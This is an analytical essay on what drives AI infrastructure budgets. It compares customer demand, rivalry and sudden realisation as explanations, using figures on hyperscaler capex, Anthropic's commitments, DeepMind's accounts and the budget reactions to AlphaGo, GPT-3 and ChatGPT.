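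Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026) explained in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver, while the prospectus it filed in October showed at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases. A cloud company can treat Anthropic's contract as firm demand, but the customers whose payments are supposed to fund that contract have mostly made no commitment. The contracts therefore shift much of the uncertainty about demand from the cloud company to Anthropic.

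Most of Anthropic's compute doesn't serve customers directly either. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on running models for customers and $9.7 billion on compute for research and future models, according to Kahn. Revenue may help pay for that research, but serving current customers doesn't require the capacity that the research uses.

Defenders of the customer view can reply that a company has to order capacity early because it takes a long time to arrive. If a data centre takes two years to build and sales are growing several-fold each year, a lab that waited for the revenue would have to turn away most of its customers. Anthropic's figures suggest it hadn't bought too much so far. Tully calculated that it earned about 67 cents per dollar spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025 and more than $2 in the second quarter of 2026.

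Some commitments are also easier to escape than their size suggests. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. The exit clause greatly reduces the amount at risk. Such flexibility isn't typical, since Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in contracts that Tully examined.

The reply about building times is reasonable, but it considerably weakens the view that budgets follow paying customers. A lab that orders capacity for 2029 is relying on a forecast of demand, which is based only partly on existing customers. The forecast also depends on how much better the lab expects AI to become, which is the kind of belief that the wake-up view emphasises.

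### What the customer view predicts

If budgets follow paying customers, a breakthrough without a product should have little effect on spending, even if it impresses researchers. Companies might hire a few specialists or start a research project, since both are cheap and easy to reverse, but they are unlikely to order data centres. Once a product appears, usage and sales should grow first, then signed contracts, then capital spending. If sales disappoint, companies are likely to postpone or cancel whatever their contracts allow.

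When capacity is short, comparing revenue with capex is a poor test of whether budgets follow paying customers. Google couldn't serve all its cloud customers in early 2026, so its earlier spending on data centres limited how much revenue it could record. Revenue and capex would then rise together even if executives ignored demand. New contracts are better evidence because customers can sign them before the capacity exists, although contracts from labs that depend on outside funding should be given less weight.

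On this view, companies with many paying AI customers should also raise spending sooner than those without. Meta does not fit this pattern well, because it makes most of its money from advertising but raised its 2026 capex forecast in April by $10 billion, to $125–145 billion. Demand inside the company might explain some of this, since AI can increase sales of existing products. According to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026), Amazon's chief executive said that shoppers who use its AI assistant, Rufus, are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. But people who ask a shopping assistant for help may already be more likely to buy something. Zuckerberg's plan to find the revenue later is also hard to reconcile with the view that budgets follow paying customers.

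## The view that budgets follow rivals

Meta's spending is easier to explain if companies also raise their budgets because they fear their competitors. In the earlier data centre example, waiting a year was the better choice at even odds unless a rival could use that year to take customers. On the rivalry view, this threat explains most of the surge, with each company spending because the others do or because it expects them to.

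In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, asks readers to imagine that they control the world's only AI company and are certain AI will matter as much as the internet. He thinks they would wait for some revenue and avoid ordering several years' worth of data centres that newer chips might make obsolete. The cloud companies can't be so patient, in his view, because they have a $250 billion market to defend. When Microsoft raises its spending, Amazon has a reason to raise its own, and vice versa. Shortages add to the pressure, since a competitor may take any land or power that a company leaves unused.

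### A race between two companies

Suppose two cloud companies share a market that will bring in $200 billion of profit before the cost of AI data centres. Each can either invest $40 billion in data centres or invest nothing. If both make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one invests, it wins 80% of the market and keeps it, because customers who have moved their data and software find it hard to switch back.

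| | B holds back | B invests |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A earns $100 billion, B earns $100 billion | A earns $40 billion, B earns $120 billion |
| A invests | A earns $120 billion, B earns $40 billion | A earns $60 billion, B earns $60 billion |

If B holds back, A earns $120 billion by investing and $100 billion by holding back. If B invests, A earns $60 billion by investing and $40 billion by holding back. A should therefore invest regardless of what B does, and the same is true for B. Each ends up with $60 billion, although each would have earned $100 billion if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back wouldn't help, because each company would gain by breaking the promise.

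With *V* as the total profit in the market, *C* as the cost of investing and *s* as the share that a lone investor wins, investing is the better choice whenever

*C* < (*s* − ½) × *V*

In the example, investing wins or protects 30% of the market, which is worth $60 billion, at a cost of $40 billion.

Both companies hold back if costs are high enough or lock-in is weak enough. If the data centres cost $70 billion, a lone investor earns $90 billion, less than it would by holding back. If its rival has already invested, a company earns $30 billion by investing too and $40 billion by staying out. If customers can switch easily and a lone investor wins only 65% of the market, investing gains a company $30 billion but still costs $40 billion.

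In all these versions, a company would make the same choice even if it never saw its rival's budget, so it isn't following anyone. That changes if falling behind also damages a business the company already has. Suppose the data centres cost $70 billion and a company that falls behind loses another $20 billion from its search engine. Neither company would invest first, but each would invest if the other did, because investing would then earn it $30 billion instead of $20 billion. Budgets could stay low for years and then jump when a challenger with less to lose acted, as Microsoft did in search after ChatGPT.

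Competition can also reduce investment. In the economic model of *Power Couple?* (2026), a dominant AI developer has a stronger incentive to expand its compute than competing developers do, because competition weakens the returns to scale. Cahn reached the opposite conclusion about a world with only one AI company. Companies have reason to race only if price competition won't eliminate the winner's profits, and it isn't clear that AI meets this condition.

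### Pichai and Zuckerberg on the risk of spending too little

Executives have described payoffs much like those in the table. During Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (23 July 2024), an analyst asked whether the industry might have too much capacity by the following year. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He added that Alphabet could use any surplus elsewhere in its business and that the infrastructure would last a long time. Alphabet's capex that quarter was $13 billion, about one-fourth of its capex in the third quarter of 2026.

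In a September 2025 interview on the *Access* podcast, Zuckerberg said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be "very unfortunate" but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). He worried that a company might build as if superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans, were five years away when it was possible in three. He also said it was "quite possible" that AI was a bubble, according to Molla in *Zuckerberg*.

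These two positions are compatible, because Zuckerberg could think the money would probably be wasted and still be right to spend it. Suppose overbuilding would waste $200 billion and being late would cost Meta $1 trillion. Building early is then the better bet if the chance of superintelligence arriving early is above about 17%.

Neither statement is strong evidence that rivals drive budgets, however. Pichai talked about investing "to be at the front", which implies a race, but Zuckerberg's example is about when the technology will arrive, which fits the wake-up view just as well. Both men were also defending large budgets that their companies had already announced.

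### Whether the race has produced a bubble

A wasteful race isn't necessarily a bubble, although some critics make the stronger claim that competition has pushed AI investment into one. In the table, both companies spend more than is good for them, but there is no bubble if investors value each company at the $60 billion it will earn. There is a bubble if investors value each at $120 billion, as though it will be the only one to invest, because they are then paying twice what the two companies can earn together.

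Cahn tried to work out how much revenue would justify the spending. In September 2023 he started with Nvidia's yearly chip revenue of about $50 billion. He doubled it because chips are about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled it again so that the businesses buying the compute could keep a gross margin of 50%:

required revenue = Nvidia's yearly chip revenue × 2 × 2

This came to $200 billion. Even after generous assumptions about what the large technology companies would earn from AI, he found a gap of $125 billion. In June 2024 he repeated the calculation in Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question* and got $600 billion, with a gap of $500 billion. OpenAI, which earned far more from AI than any other start-up, had revenue of $3.4 billion. In July 2026 *OpenAI loses top exec Fidji Simo*, in the newsletter StrictlyVC, gave Cahn's latest figures as $1.5 trillion of infrastructure spending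 for the year and $3 trillion of required revenue.

The equipment bought in one year has to bring in the $3 trillion over its whole life, or $600 billion a year for five years. But if companies keep buying at the same rate, they will eventually have five years' worth of equipment running and will need $3 trillion every year. Half of that would cover their costs, since Cahn's second doubling allows for a profit. Even so, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to only $68 billion a year.

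The gap has evidently not stopped companies from spending, which makes sense if they are mainly worried about falling behind. Whether they get their money back depends heavily on how long the equipment stays useful. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give a simplified condition for AI infrastructure to pay for itself:

yearly AI revenue ≥ capex / *L* + operating costs + *r* × *K*

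Here *L* is the useful life in years, *K* is the capital invested and *r* is the yearly cost of that capital. If a $10 billion data centre has operating costs of $1 billion a year and a 10% cost of capital, it needs revenue of $4 billion a year if it lasts five years. If better chips make it obsolete after three, it needs about $5.3 billion a year. Cahn expected older chips to lose value quickly because Nvidia had announced a new one with 2.5 times the performance at a 25% higher price, which would halve the cost of a given amount of computing.

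Wang and Chen also propose a way to judge whether AI is in a bubble. They would measure how exposed each company is to AI, estimate the value of its future cash flows, test its share price for explosive growth, track the hype around it and check whether its capex can pay for itself. They treat chips, cloud platforms, data centres, AI labs and applications separately because one part of the industry can be overpriced while another is not. Their study reviews earlier research and outlines future tests but contains no new estimates.

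They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They worry most about highly valued private labs, application companies with thin profits and speculative data centre projects, and less about the leading infrastructure companies, which already have large revenues. Their conclusion is plausible but hard to prove wrong, since almost any mix of winners and losers would fit it. Statistical tests of share prices don't settle the matter either. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, found strong signs of a bubble in Alphabet and the chip manufacturer TSMC, while the standard test in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) found no explosive episode in the Nasdaq index as a whole between 2020 and 2025.

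### Suppliers that finance their customers

Companies that can't afford to match their rivals' spending on their own may still be able to if their suppliers help pay. Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip company reports $10 billion of sales and owns part of the lab, but has only $3 billion less cash. If the lab fails, the chip company loses only that $3 billion. Anyone who treats the $10 billion of sales as ordinary demand will overestimate how much customers can pay from their own resources.

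Cloud companies can do the same with the labs they invest in. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that these investors have little reason to limit a lab's spending on compute, because that spending is their revenue and helps justify a higher valuation for the lab.

Nvidia has done this on the largest scale. It has made at least 293 deals since 2023 and built an investment portfolio worth more than $100 billion, according to *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026). For example, it owns 10% of CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out. But Wang and Chen put Nvidia's data centre sales at $75.2 billion for a single quarter. The portfolio is worth only about four months of those sales, so these investments can't account for most of the demand for its chips.

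Guarantees may matter more. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to put up to $100 billion into OpenAI's infrastructure, but by February 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling the sum "never a commitment". The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026) describes a later plan, reported in July, for Nvidia to guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data centre. A guarantee costs the supplier nothing unless the customer stops paying. That would probably happen because demand for AI had fallen, so the supplier would have to cover the bills while its own sales were shrinking.

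The Federal Reserve raised similar concerns in its November 2026 report on financial stability. Chip designers often guarantee a minimum resale value for chips that smaller companies use as loan collateral, according to 樊's (2026) Chinese summary of the report, *美联储重磅报告*. Debt issued for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Seven companies also had about $3 trillion of AI commitments that did not appear as debt on their balance sheets, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. These obligations make it harder for companies to cut AI spending, even if their competitors do.

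### Replies to the bubble argument

Defenders of the spending point to capacity shortages at Google and Microsoft, which suggest that customers use new data centres as soon as they open. Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% in the year to the second quarter. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed the growth to strong demand for AI infrastructure and services. This is good evidence that data centres are being used. But AI labs use part of the capacity for research, which some of them pay for with investors' money. A full data centre can also lose money if prices drop far enough, and StrictlyVC's newsletter cited a report that AI chip prices were falling as supply grew.

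Another reply is that defensive investment can be worthwhile even when profits fall. Once B has invested, A earns $20 billion more by investing too, although its profit is still $40 billion lower than if neither had invested. Shareholders who compare A's profit with earlier years will think it wasted the money, even though A would have earned less without investing.

AI may also make the whole market larger. If total profit rose from $200 billion to $300 billion when both companies invested, each would earn $110 billion, more than if both held back. The budgets would look the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, so we couldn't tell which game the companies were playing until the profits came in. The four hyperscalers expect their free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capex, to grow sharply in 2028, according to a note by the economist Torsten Slok that StrictlyVC cited.

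### How the three views differ

If two companies raise their budgets in the same month, one may be copying the other, or both may have received more orders. Better evidence of rivalry would be a company raising its spending soon after a competitor does, without new orders of its own and despite shareholder complaints.

Cheaper AI could raise or lower spending. If each answer takes half as much compute but customers ask for three times as many, total compute use rises by 50%. But if competitors can cheaply copy a leading model, the leader gains less from investing, and the race may end.

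Governments earn little from selling AI, so under the customer view they have few reasons to pay for data centres beyond their own use. They have more reason to spend under the other two views. The table shows what each view predicts if it is the main explanation.

| Question | Sudden realisation | Paying customers | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a demonstration alone move budgets? | Yes, if it convinces investors or executives of AI's value | No, apart from some hiring and research | Only if a competitor acts on it or seems likely to |
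| Do markets lead or follow? | Share prices rise before budgets and before much revenue | Share prices follow sales and orders but may rise before capex | Budgets follow competitors, even when a company's own shares fall |
| How fast does spending rise? | It breaks suddenly from its trend until supply runs short | It rises after sales and contracts, often about a year later | It rises in rounds, soon after each competitor's move |
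| What does cheaper AI do to spending? | Raises it if people see it as a sign of faster progress | Raises it if usage grows by more than costs fall | Keeps it high unless cheap copying removes the leader's advantage |
| Do governments follow? | Yes, once officials recognise AI's value | Mostly as buyers of AI services | Yes, when a rival country spends or seems about to |

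## Did AlphaGo change corporate budgets? Spending and hiring from 2016 to 2022

AlphaGo is a good test of whether a demonstration alone can change budgets. Its win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 made news worldwide, but Google had no Go program to sell. South Korea's government promised new money for AI within days, and China published a national AI plan the following year. Companies also spent more on AI after 2016, mainly on researchers and self-driving cars, but much of this spending had begun before the match.

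### DeepMind's accounts

AlphaGo was more likely to change DeepMind's budget than any other. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 for a reported £400 million, and British law requires DeepMind to publish yearly accounts. Its staff and related costs, which include pay, travel and office equipment, rose from £44.2 million in 2015 to £104.7 million in 2016, according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017).

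The later staff costs in the table come from eFinancialCareers (2019) for 2017, Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019) for 2018, The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* (2020) for 2019, Analytics India Magazine for 2020, and DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) for the last two years shown.

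| Year | Staff and related costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £105 million | £124 million loss |
| 2017 | £200 million | £302 million loss |
| 2018 | £398 million | £470 million loss |
| 2019 | £468 million | £477 million loss |
| 2020 | £473 million | £44 million profit |
| 2021 | £969 million | £102 million profit |
| 2022 | £595 million | £61 million profit |

DeepMind's profits came from other Alphabet companies, not outside customers. Those companies pay it a fee for research, which in 2021 and 2022 equalled its expenses plus a margin of 7–9%, so its revenue goes up whenever it spends more. In earlier years the fee covered only a fraction of its costs. DeepMind borrowed the rest from its parent, and Google later wrote off £1.1 billion of debt and interest.

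DeepMind's staff costs grew ninefold between 2015 and 2018. This is consistent with AlphaGo having convinced Alphabet to back the laboratory, but DeepMind was a young company with a rich new owner and would probably have grown quickly anyway. Some of the people it paid in 2016 had also joined before the match. Growth slowed to 18% in 2019 and 1% in 2020, so any enthusiasm AlphaGo created didn't keep the budget rising quickly for long.

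The jump in 2021 is harder to interpret. Staff costs doubled, then fell by 39% in 2022, and DeepMind's directors attributed that year's lower expenses to staff costs, including pay in shares. A change in share awards can alter staff costs substantially even if nobody is hired or leaves. Meanwhile, other expenses rose from £284 million to £415 million. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, total expenses increased by 38% to £1.39 billion, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024).

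None of these sums was large for Alphabet. DeepMind's loss in 2016 was about $162 million, less than 1% of the $19 billion that Alphabet earned that year. DeepMind also owned almost no hardware, because it ran its experiments on Google's machines. At the end of 2022, the computer equipment on its books was worth about £1,000. Any data centre spending that AlphaGo prompted would therefore appear in Google's capex, where a research laboratory's share was too small to notice.

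### The contest for researchers

Pay was the first part of corporate AI budgets to rise, and companies were already competing for researchers by 2016. They often bought small companies just to hire all their staff at once. In 2013 Google paid $44 million for DNNresearch, which had no products and whose only employees were Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto. The three had built AlexNet, a neural network that won an image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. In early 2015 Uber hired about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre to work on self-driving cars.

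Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's two students, left Google to help found OpenAI, which, as a non-profit, had to disclose what it paid its leading staff. It paid him more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018). Ian Goodfellow, another recruit from Google, received more than $800,000 although he only joined in March. Both figures included signing bonuses. Sutskever said he had turned down offers worth several times as much, which is plausible because OpenAI couldn't offer shares. His pay fell to about $749,000 in 2017 and $175,000 in 2018, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, so much of the 2016 sum was probably paid to get him to move.

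Less famous researchers were also highly paid. A New York Times report from October 2017, republished by Gulf News as *Tech companies go for broke on AI talent*, said that typical AI specialists earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares, including some fresh out of university. CIO Dive reported that carmakers were also competing for AI talent and that only about 10,000 people in the world had advanced AI skills. By the following spring, the Canadian company Element AI estimated that 22,000 people could do serious AI research, about double its estimate of a year earlier. Such counts depend heavily on who qualifies, but both imply that demand far exceeded supply.

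Even so, if all 22,000 had earned $400,000 a year, their combined pay would have been $8.8 billion, only about 9% of the four hyperscalers' capex in 2020. A company could double its research team in a few months for a small part of that sum, without first deciding how to use a huge AI data centre.

The hiring contest that Meta led in 2025 was far more expensive. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, about 50 times what OpenAI had paid Sutskever in 2016. Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its key staff, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by the university's AI institute. The data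 centre budgets came before this contest and had raised the value of people who could use them well. If a company spends $70 billion a year on compute, a researcher who makes it 1% more productive is worth $700 million. Stanford HAI also found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017.

### OpenAI's $1 billion pledge

OpenAI launched in December 2015, three months before AlphaGo's match, with $1 billion in commitments from Elon Musk, Amazon's cloud unit and others. The announcement said OpenAI expected to spend "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years" (reprinted in Future of Life Institute, 2015). According to OpenAI (2024), the founders had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them in an email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't give.

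The yearly contributions in OpenAI's tax filings add up to about $133 million for 2016 to 2020, or 13% of the pledge. OpenAI says that less than $45 million came from Musk. In 2023 he put his donations at $100 million, but in April 2026 he testified in court that he had given $38 million (Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026)). Using the original announcement to measure AI spending in this period would overstate OpenAI's part more than sevenfold.

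The filings also show that OpenAI's spending shifted away from salaries in 2018. Salaries made up 59% of its $11.2 million of expenses in 2016 and 51% of $28.7 million in 2017. In 2018 expenses rose to $51.5 million, but spending on salaries fell slightly and made up only 26% of the total. Other costs almost tripled, from $14 million to $38 million. The summary figures don't itemize these costs, but the increase probably went mostly to compute, since a software laboratory has little else to buy on that scale. In early 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that building AI as capable as people would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise.

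OpenAI created a for-profit company, and in July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it. This was more than seven times what OpenAI's donors gave in five years, but only about 5% of Microsoft's yearly capital spending at the time, if Jones's round figure of $20 billion is right.

The best direct evidence of AlphaGo's effect on a rival's budget is an email that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates a month before the deal. A court released it in 2024. Scott admitted that he had dismissed the AI laboratories while they competed to build the most impressive game-playing systems. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft struggled to copy, and he worried that Microsoft was years behind Google. Three years of victories at games had not been enough to start the rivalry. However,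 the email is only one executive's account, written to support a deal he wanted.

### Self-driving cars

Carmakers and technology companies invested much more in self-driving cars than anyone did in game-playing AI. The Brookings Institution counted about $80 billion of investments and acquisitions between August 2014 and June 2017, using a broad definition that included suppliers. Ford committed $1 billion to the start-up Argo AI in February 2017, and a month later Intel agreed to buy Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, for $15.3 billion.

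AlphaGo may have made some of these buyers more confident in neural networks, but it didn't start the rush. General Motors announced its purchase of the self-driving start-up Cruise on 11 March 2016, between AlphaGo's second and third games, after negotiations that must have begun earlier.

The investment in self-driving cars doesn't fit well with the view that budgets follow paying customers, because there were hardly any. Carmakers were betting on a huge future market and were afraid that Google or Uber would take it from them. Argo's two main backers, Ford and Volkswagen, shut the company down in 2022. With self-driving cars, unlike Go, any executive could see what the finished product would be and who would buy it. Large companies were evidently willing to put billions into unproven AI under those conditions, so a shortage of money can't explain why they spent so little on DeepMind's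 kind of research.

### How training runs grew while budgets didn't

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. The analysis covered systems from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, an October 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned Go without studying human games.

This sounds like a spending boom, but the starting point was tiny. AlexNet trained for under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Suppose that renting them would have cost $100 and that compute became ten times cheaper by 2017:

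$100 × 300,000 / 10 = $3 million

An estimate based on GPT-3 gives a similar answer. GPT-3 used about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and Jones estimated GPT-3's compute cost at $5 million, which suggests about $2.5 million for AlphaGo Zero. That is roughly 1% of DeepMind's staff costs for 2017. In Davidson's terms, almost all the growth came from the largest run using a larger share of the world's compute, and hardly any came from increased purchases of compute worldwide.

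Compute could follow OpenAI's trend for five years without anyone approving a large budget, but not for ten. Another 300,000-fold increase, even if compute again became ten times cheaper, would raise the cost of a single run to $90 billion, close to the hyperscalers' total capex in 2020.

The trend had already ended. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by Gwern, placed GPT-3 on OpenAI's chart at 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day). OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero was about 1,860. Compute for the largest runs had therefore only doubled in two and a half years, while doubling every 3.4 months would have increased it more than 500-fold. Epoch AI later studied a much larger set of models and found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. At that rate, it would have grown about 1,300-fold over the five years OpenAI covered.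 AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time, so ending the trend line there made growth look too steep.

Jones's figures for the large companies' budgets show that a lack of money can't explain the stall. The doubts about scaling that Gwern saw at Google's laboratories are a more likely reason.

### Corporate AI investment from 2013 to 2025

Stanford HAI publishes the longest yearly record of AI investment by companies, using data from the analytics firm Quid. Each year's figure is the worldwide total of takeovers of AI companies, minority stakes, private funding and public share offerings.

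| Year | Corporate AI investment | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $14.6 billion | – |
| 2014 | $19.0 billion | +31% |
| 2015 | $25.4 billion | +34% |
| 2016 | $33.8 billion | +33% |
| 2017 | $53.7 billion | +59% |
| 2018 | $79.6 billion | +48% |
| 2019 | $103.3 billion | +30% |
| 2020 | $221.9 billion | +115% |
| 2021 | $360.7 billion | +63% |
| 2022 | $253.3 billion | −30% |
| 2023 | $201.0 billion | −21% |
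| 2024 | $253.0 billion | +26% |
| 2025 | $581.7 billion | +130% |

These figures measure deals, so they exclude the data centres that hyperscalers build for themselves and what Alphabet pays DeepMind to do research. Much of the money in a takeover goes to the previous shareholders and doesn't fund new research.

The largest swings in investment before 2024 probably had little to do with AI. Investment more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, when interest rates were near zero and takeovers and share offerings boomed across the economy. It then fell for two years as rates rose. In 2023 it was 44% below its 2021 peak, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4, which eventually led to record spending, were already available.

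AI investment grew 33% in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, after growing 31% and 34% in the two years before. Growth sped up in 2017, and by 2019 investment was a third higher than the roughly $77 billion it would have reached at its 2013–2015 pace. A one-year lag would fit companies that saw AlphaGo, decided they needed AI and went looking for something to buy. But two years of growth are a weak baseline, and a few big deals can shift the early totals. Intel's purchase of Mobileye alone accounts for about three-quarters of the $19.9 billion increase in 2017, if Quid counts Mobileye as an AI company.

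### Whether AlphaGo caused any of it

Most of the spending was a response to AlexNet, which showed in 2012 that neural networks worked far better with more data and faster chips. Companies could use the result almost at once in image search, speech recognition and advertising. Google's purchases of DNNresearch and DeepMind, Uber's hiring in Pittsburgh and the founding of OpenAI all came after AlexNet and before AlphaGo's match. Google had been running its own AI chips, the TPUs, in its data centres since 2015, and AlphaGo used them to beat Lee Sedol, so in that sense AlphaGo was itself a result of higher AI budgets.

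AlphaGo probably had some effect on corporate budgets. Without such a famous success, DeepMind would have found it harder to justify losing £470 million in a year. The publicity must also have helped it recruit. AlphaGo may also have made directors at other companies more willing to approve an AI team, although it's hard to find one who credited it with a particular budget. A reasonable guess is that AlphaGo affected hundreds of millions of dollars of spending, mostly at Alphabet, and brought forward some hiring that would have happened anyway.

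This doesn't rule out the wake-up view, because mastering Go gave executives little reason to think that AI could soon do paid work. AlphaGo needed a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, and few office jobs have either. Companies also took a long time to find uses for AI of any kind. Yu and colleagues found from annual filings that only 5% of S&P 500 firms were using AI in production in 2022, six years after the match.

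## Why did GPT-3 move budgets so little and ChatGPT so much?

GPT-3 is harder to reconcile with the wake-up view than AlphaGo is, because it could write emails, summaries and simple code, which companies pay people to produce. ChatGPT came from the same company two and a half years later and used the same basic technology. Yet large companies hardly changed their budgets after GPT-3, while Google was reassigning staff within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Comparing the two launches is the closest thing in this period to a natural experiment, but it is imperfect because ChatGPT was free and came out in a very different economy, and OpenAI could not have built it without GPT-3.

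### The two years after GPT-3

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 with no blog post or press campaign. Many researchers found the results disappointing for such a large model, as Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022). Opinion improved over the summer, when OpenAI let selected developers use the model in their own programs through an API. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access (OpenAI, 2020).

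Investors were interested in GPT-3 but unsure what to do with it. In *16 Minutes on the News #37*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Chen and Chokshi (2020) discussed whether a start-up could build a customer support agent on the model. Chen thought it was too early to tell, but he hoped a later version would cut what a young company spends on data and machine learning from $5 million to $100,000.

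The sums involved were small. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that the hardware for developing GPT-3 cost about $4 million, close to Jones's estimate. Their figure includes experiments but counts only the value the chips lost during the work. In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which let it use the model in its own products while OpenAI kept selling access through the API (Microsoft, 2020).

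Gwern had forecast that few organisations would change their approach to research because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". In late October 2020 he noted that nobody had published a model close to GPT-3's size. But according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind trained one, Gopher, for 920 hours that November and December and did not publish the result for a year.

The table compares the largest models from DeepMind and Google with GPT-3, using compute figures from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

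| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Training compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 1 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.8 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 8 |

In 2021 Huawei and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in China, and Naver in South Korea, also each announced a model with at least 200 billion parameters. Gwern found the output of the Chinese models mostly underwhelming. Parameter counts are a poor guide to spending. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took slightly more compute to train, because DeepMind trained it on far more text. The Beijing model, Wu Dao 2.0, had 1.75 trillion parameters but used only a small part of them for each word.

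Nobody published the run 100 times larger than GPT-3 that Jones had expected within months. PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3 and came 23 months later, which means compute doubled about every eight months. At the six-month doubling time that Epoch AI found for the period since 2010, it would have grown about 14-fold. If GPT-3 had persuaded companies with large budgets to spend more, compute growth should have sped up first in the largest training runs, but it did not in the published ones.

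Nine months after his forecast, Jones wrote that convincing the people with those budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought". He had assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 about as strongly as he did, but he knew nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He still saw a substantial chance of a training run ten times larger within 18 months, and PaLM came fairly close to that.

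OpenAI came closer than any other developer to Jones's original forecast. It trained GPT-4 in 2022 and released it in March 2023. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 at $90 million, more than 20 times their figure for GPT-3. *Report on Frontier Model Training*, working from OpenAI's reported fundraising and spending, estimates a total cost of half a billion dollars. Unlike the richer companies Jones had in mind, OpenAI already believed in larger models before GPT-3.

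### The first months after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that more than a million people had tried it within six days. *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* (Kahn, 2023) reported that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Alphabet's shares fell 12% between the launch and the end of the year, although other technology shares also fell that December.

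Three weeks after the launch, the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz, who had obtained a memo and a recording of a meeting, wrote that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google had moved people from research, Trust and Safety and other teams to develop AI products before its May conference. Pichai later denied declaring a code red but said he had asked teams to move with urgency. He also brought the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into several strategy meetings, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*.

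Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. An error in the announcement cost Alphabet $100 billion of market value within 48 hours of journalists reporting it, according to Kahn. In April Pichai merged Google Brain and DeepMind and told the new laboratory to concentrate on a rival to OpenAI's models. Gwern says this ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single model it had trained to chat, play games and control robots. In February Meta had also gathered its generative AI teams into one product group.

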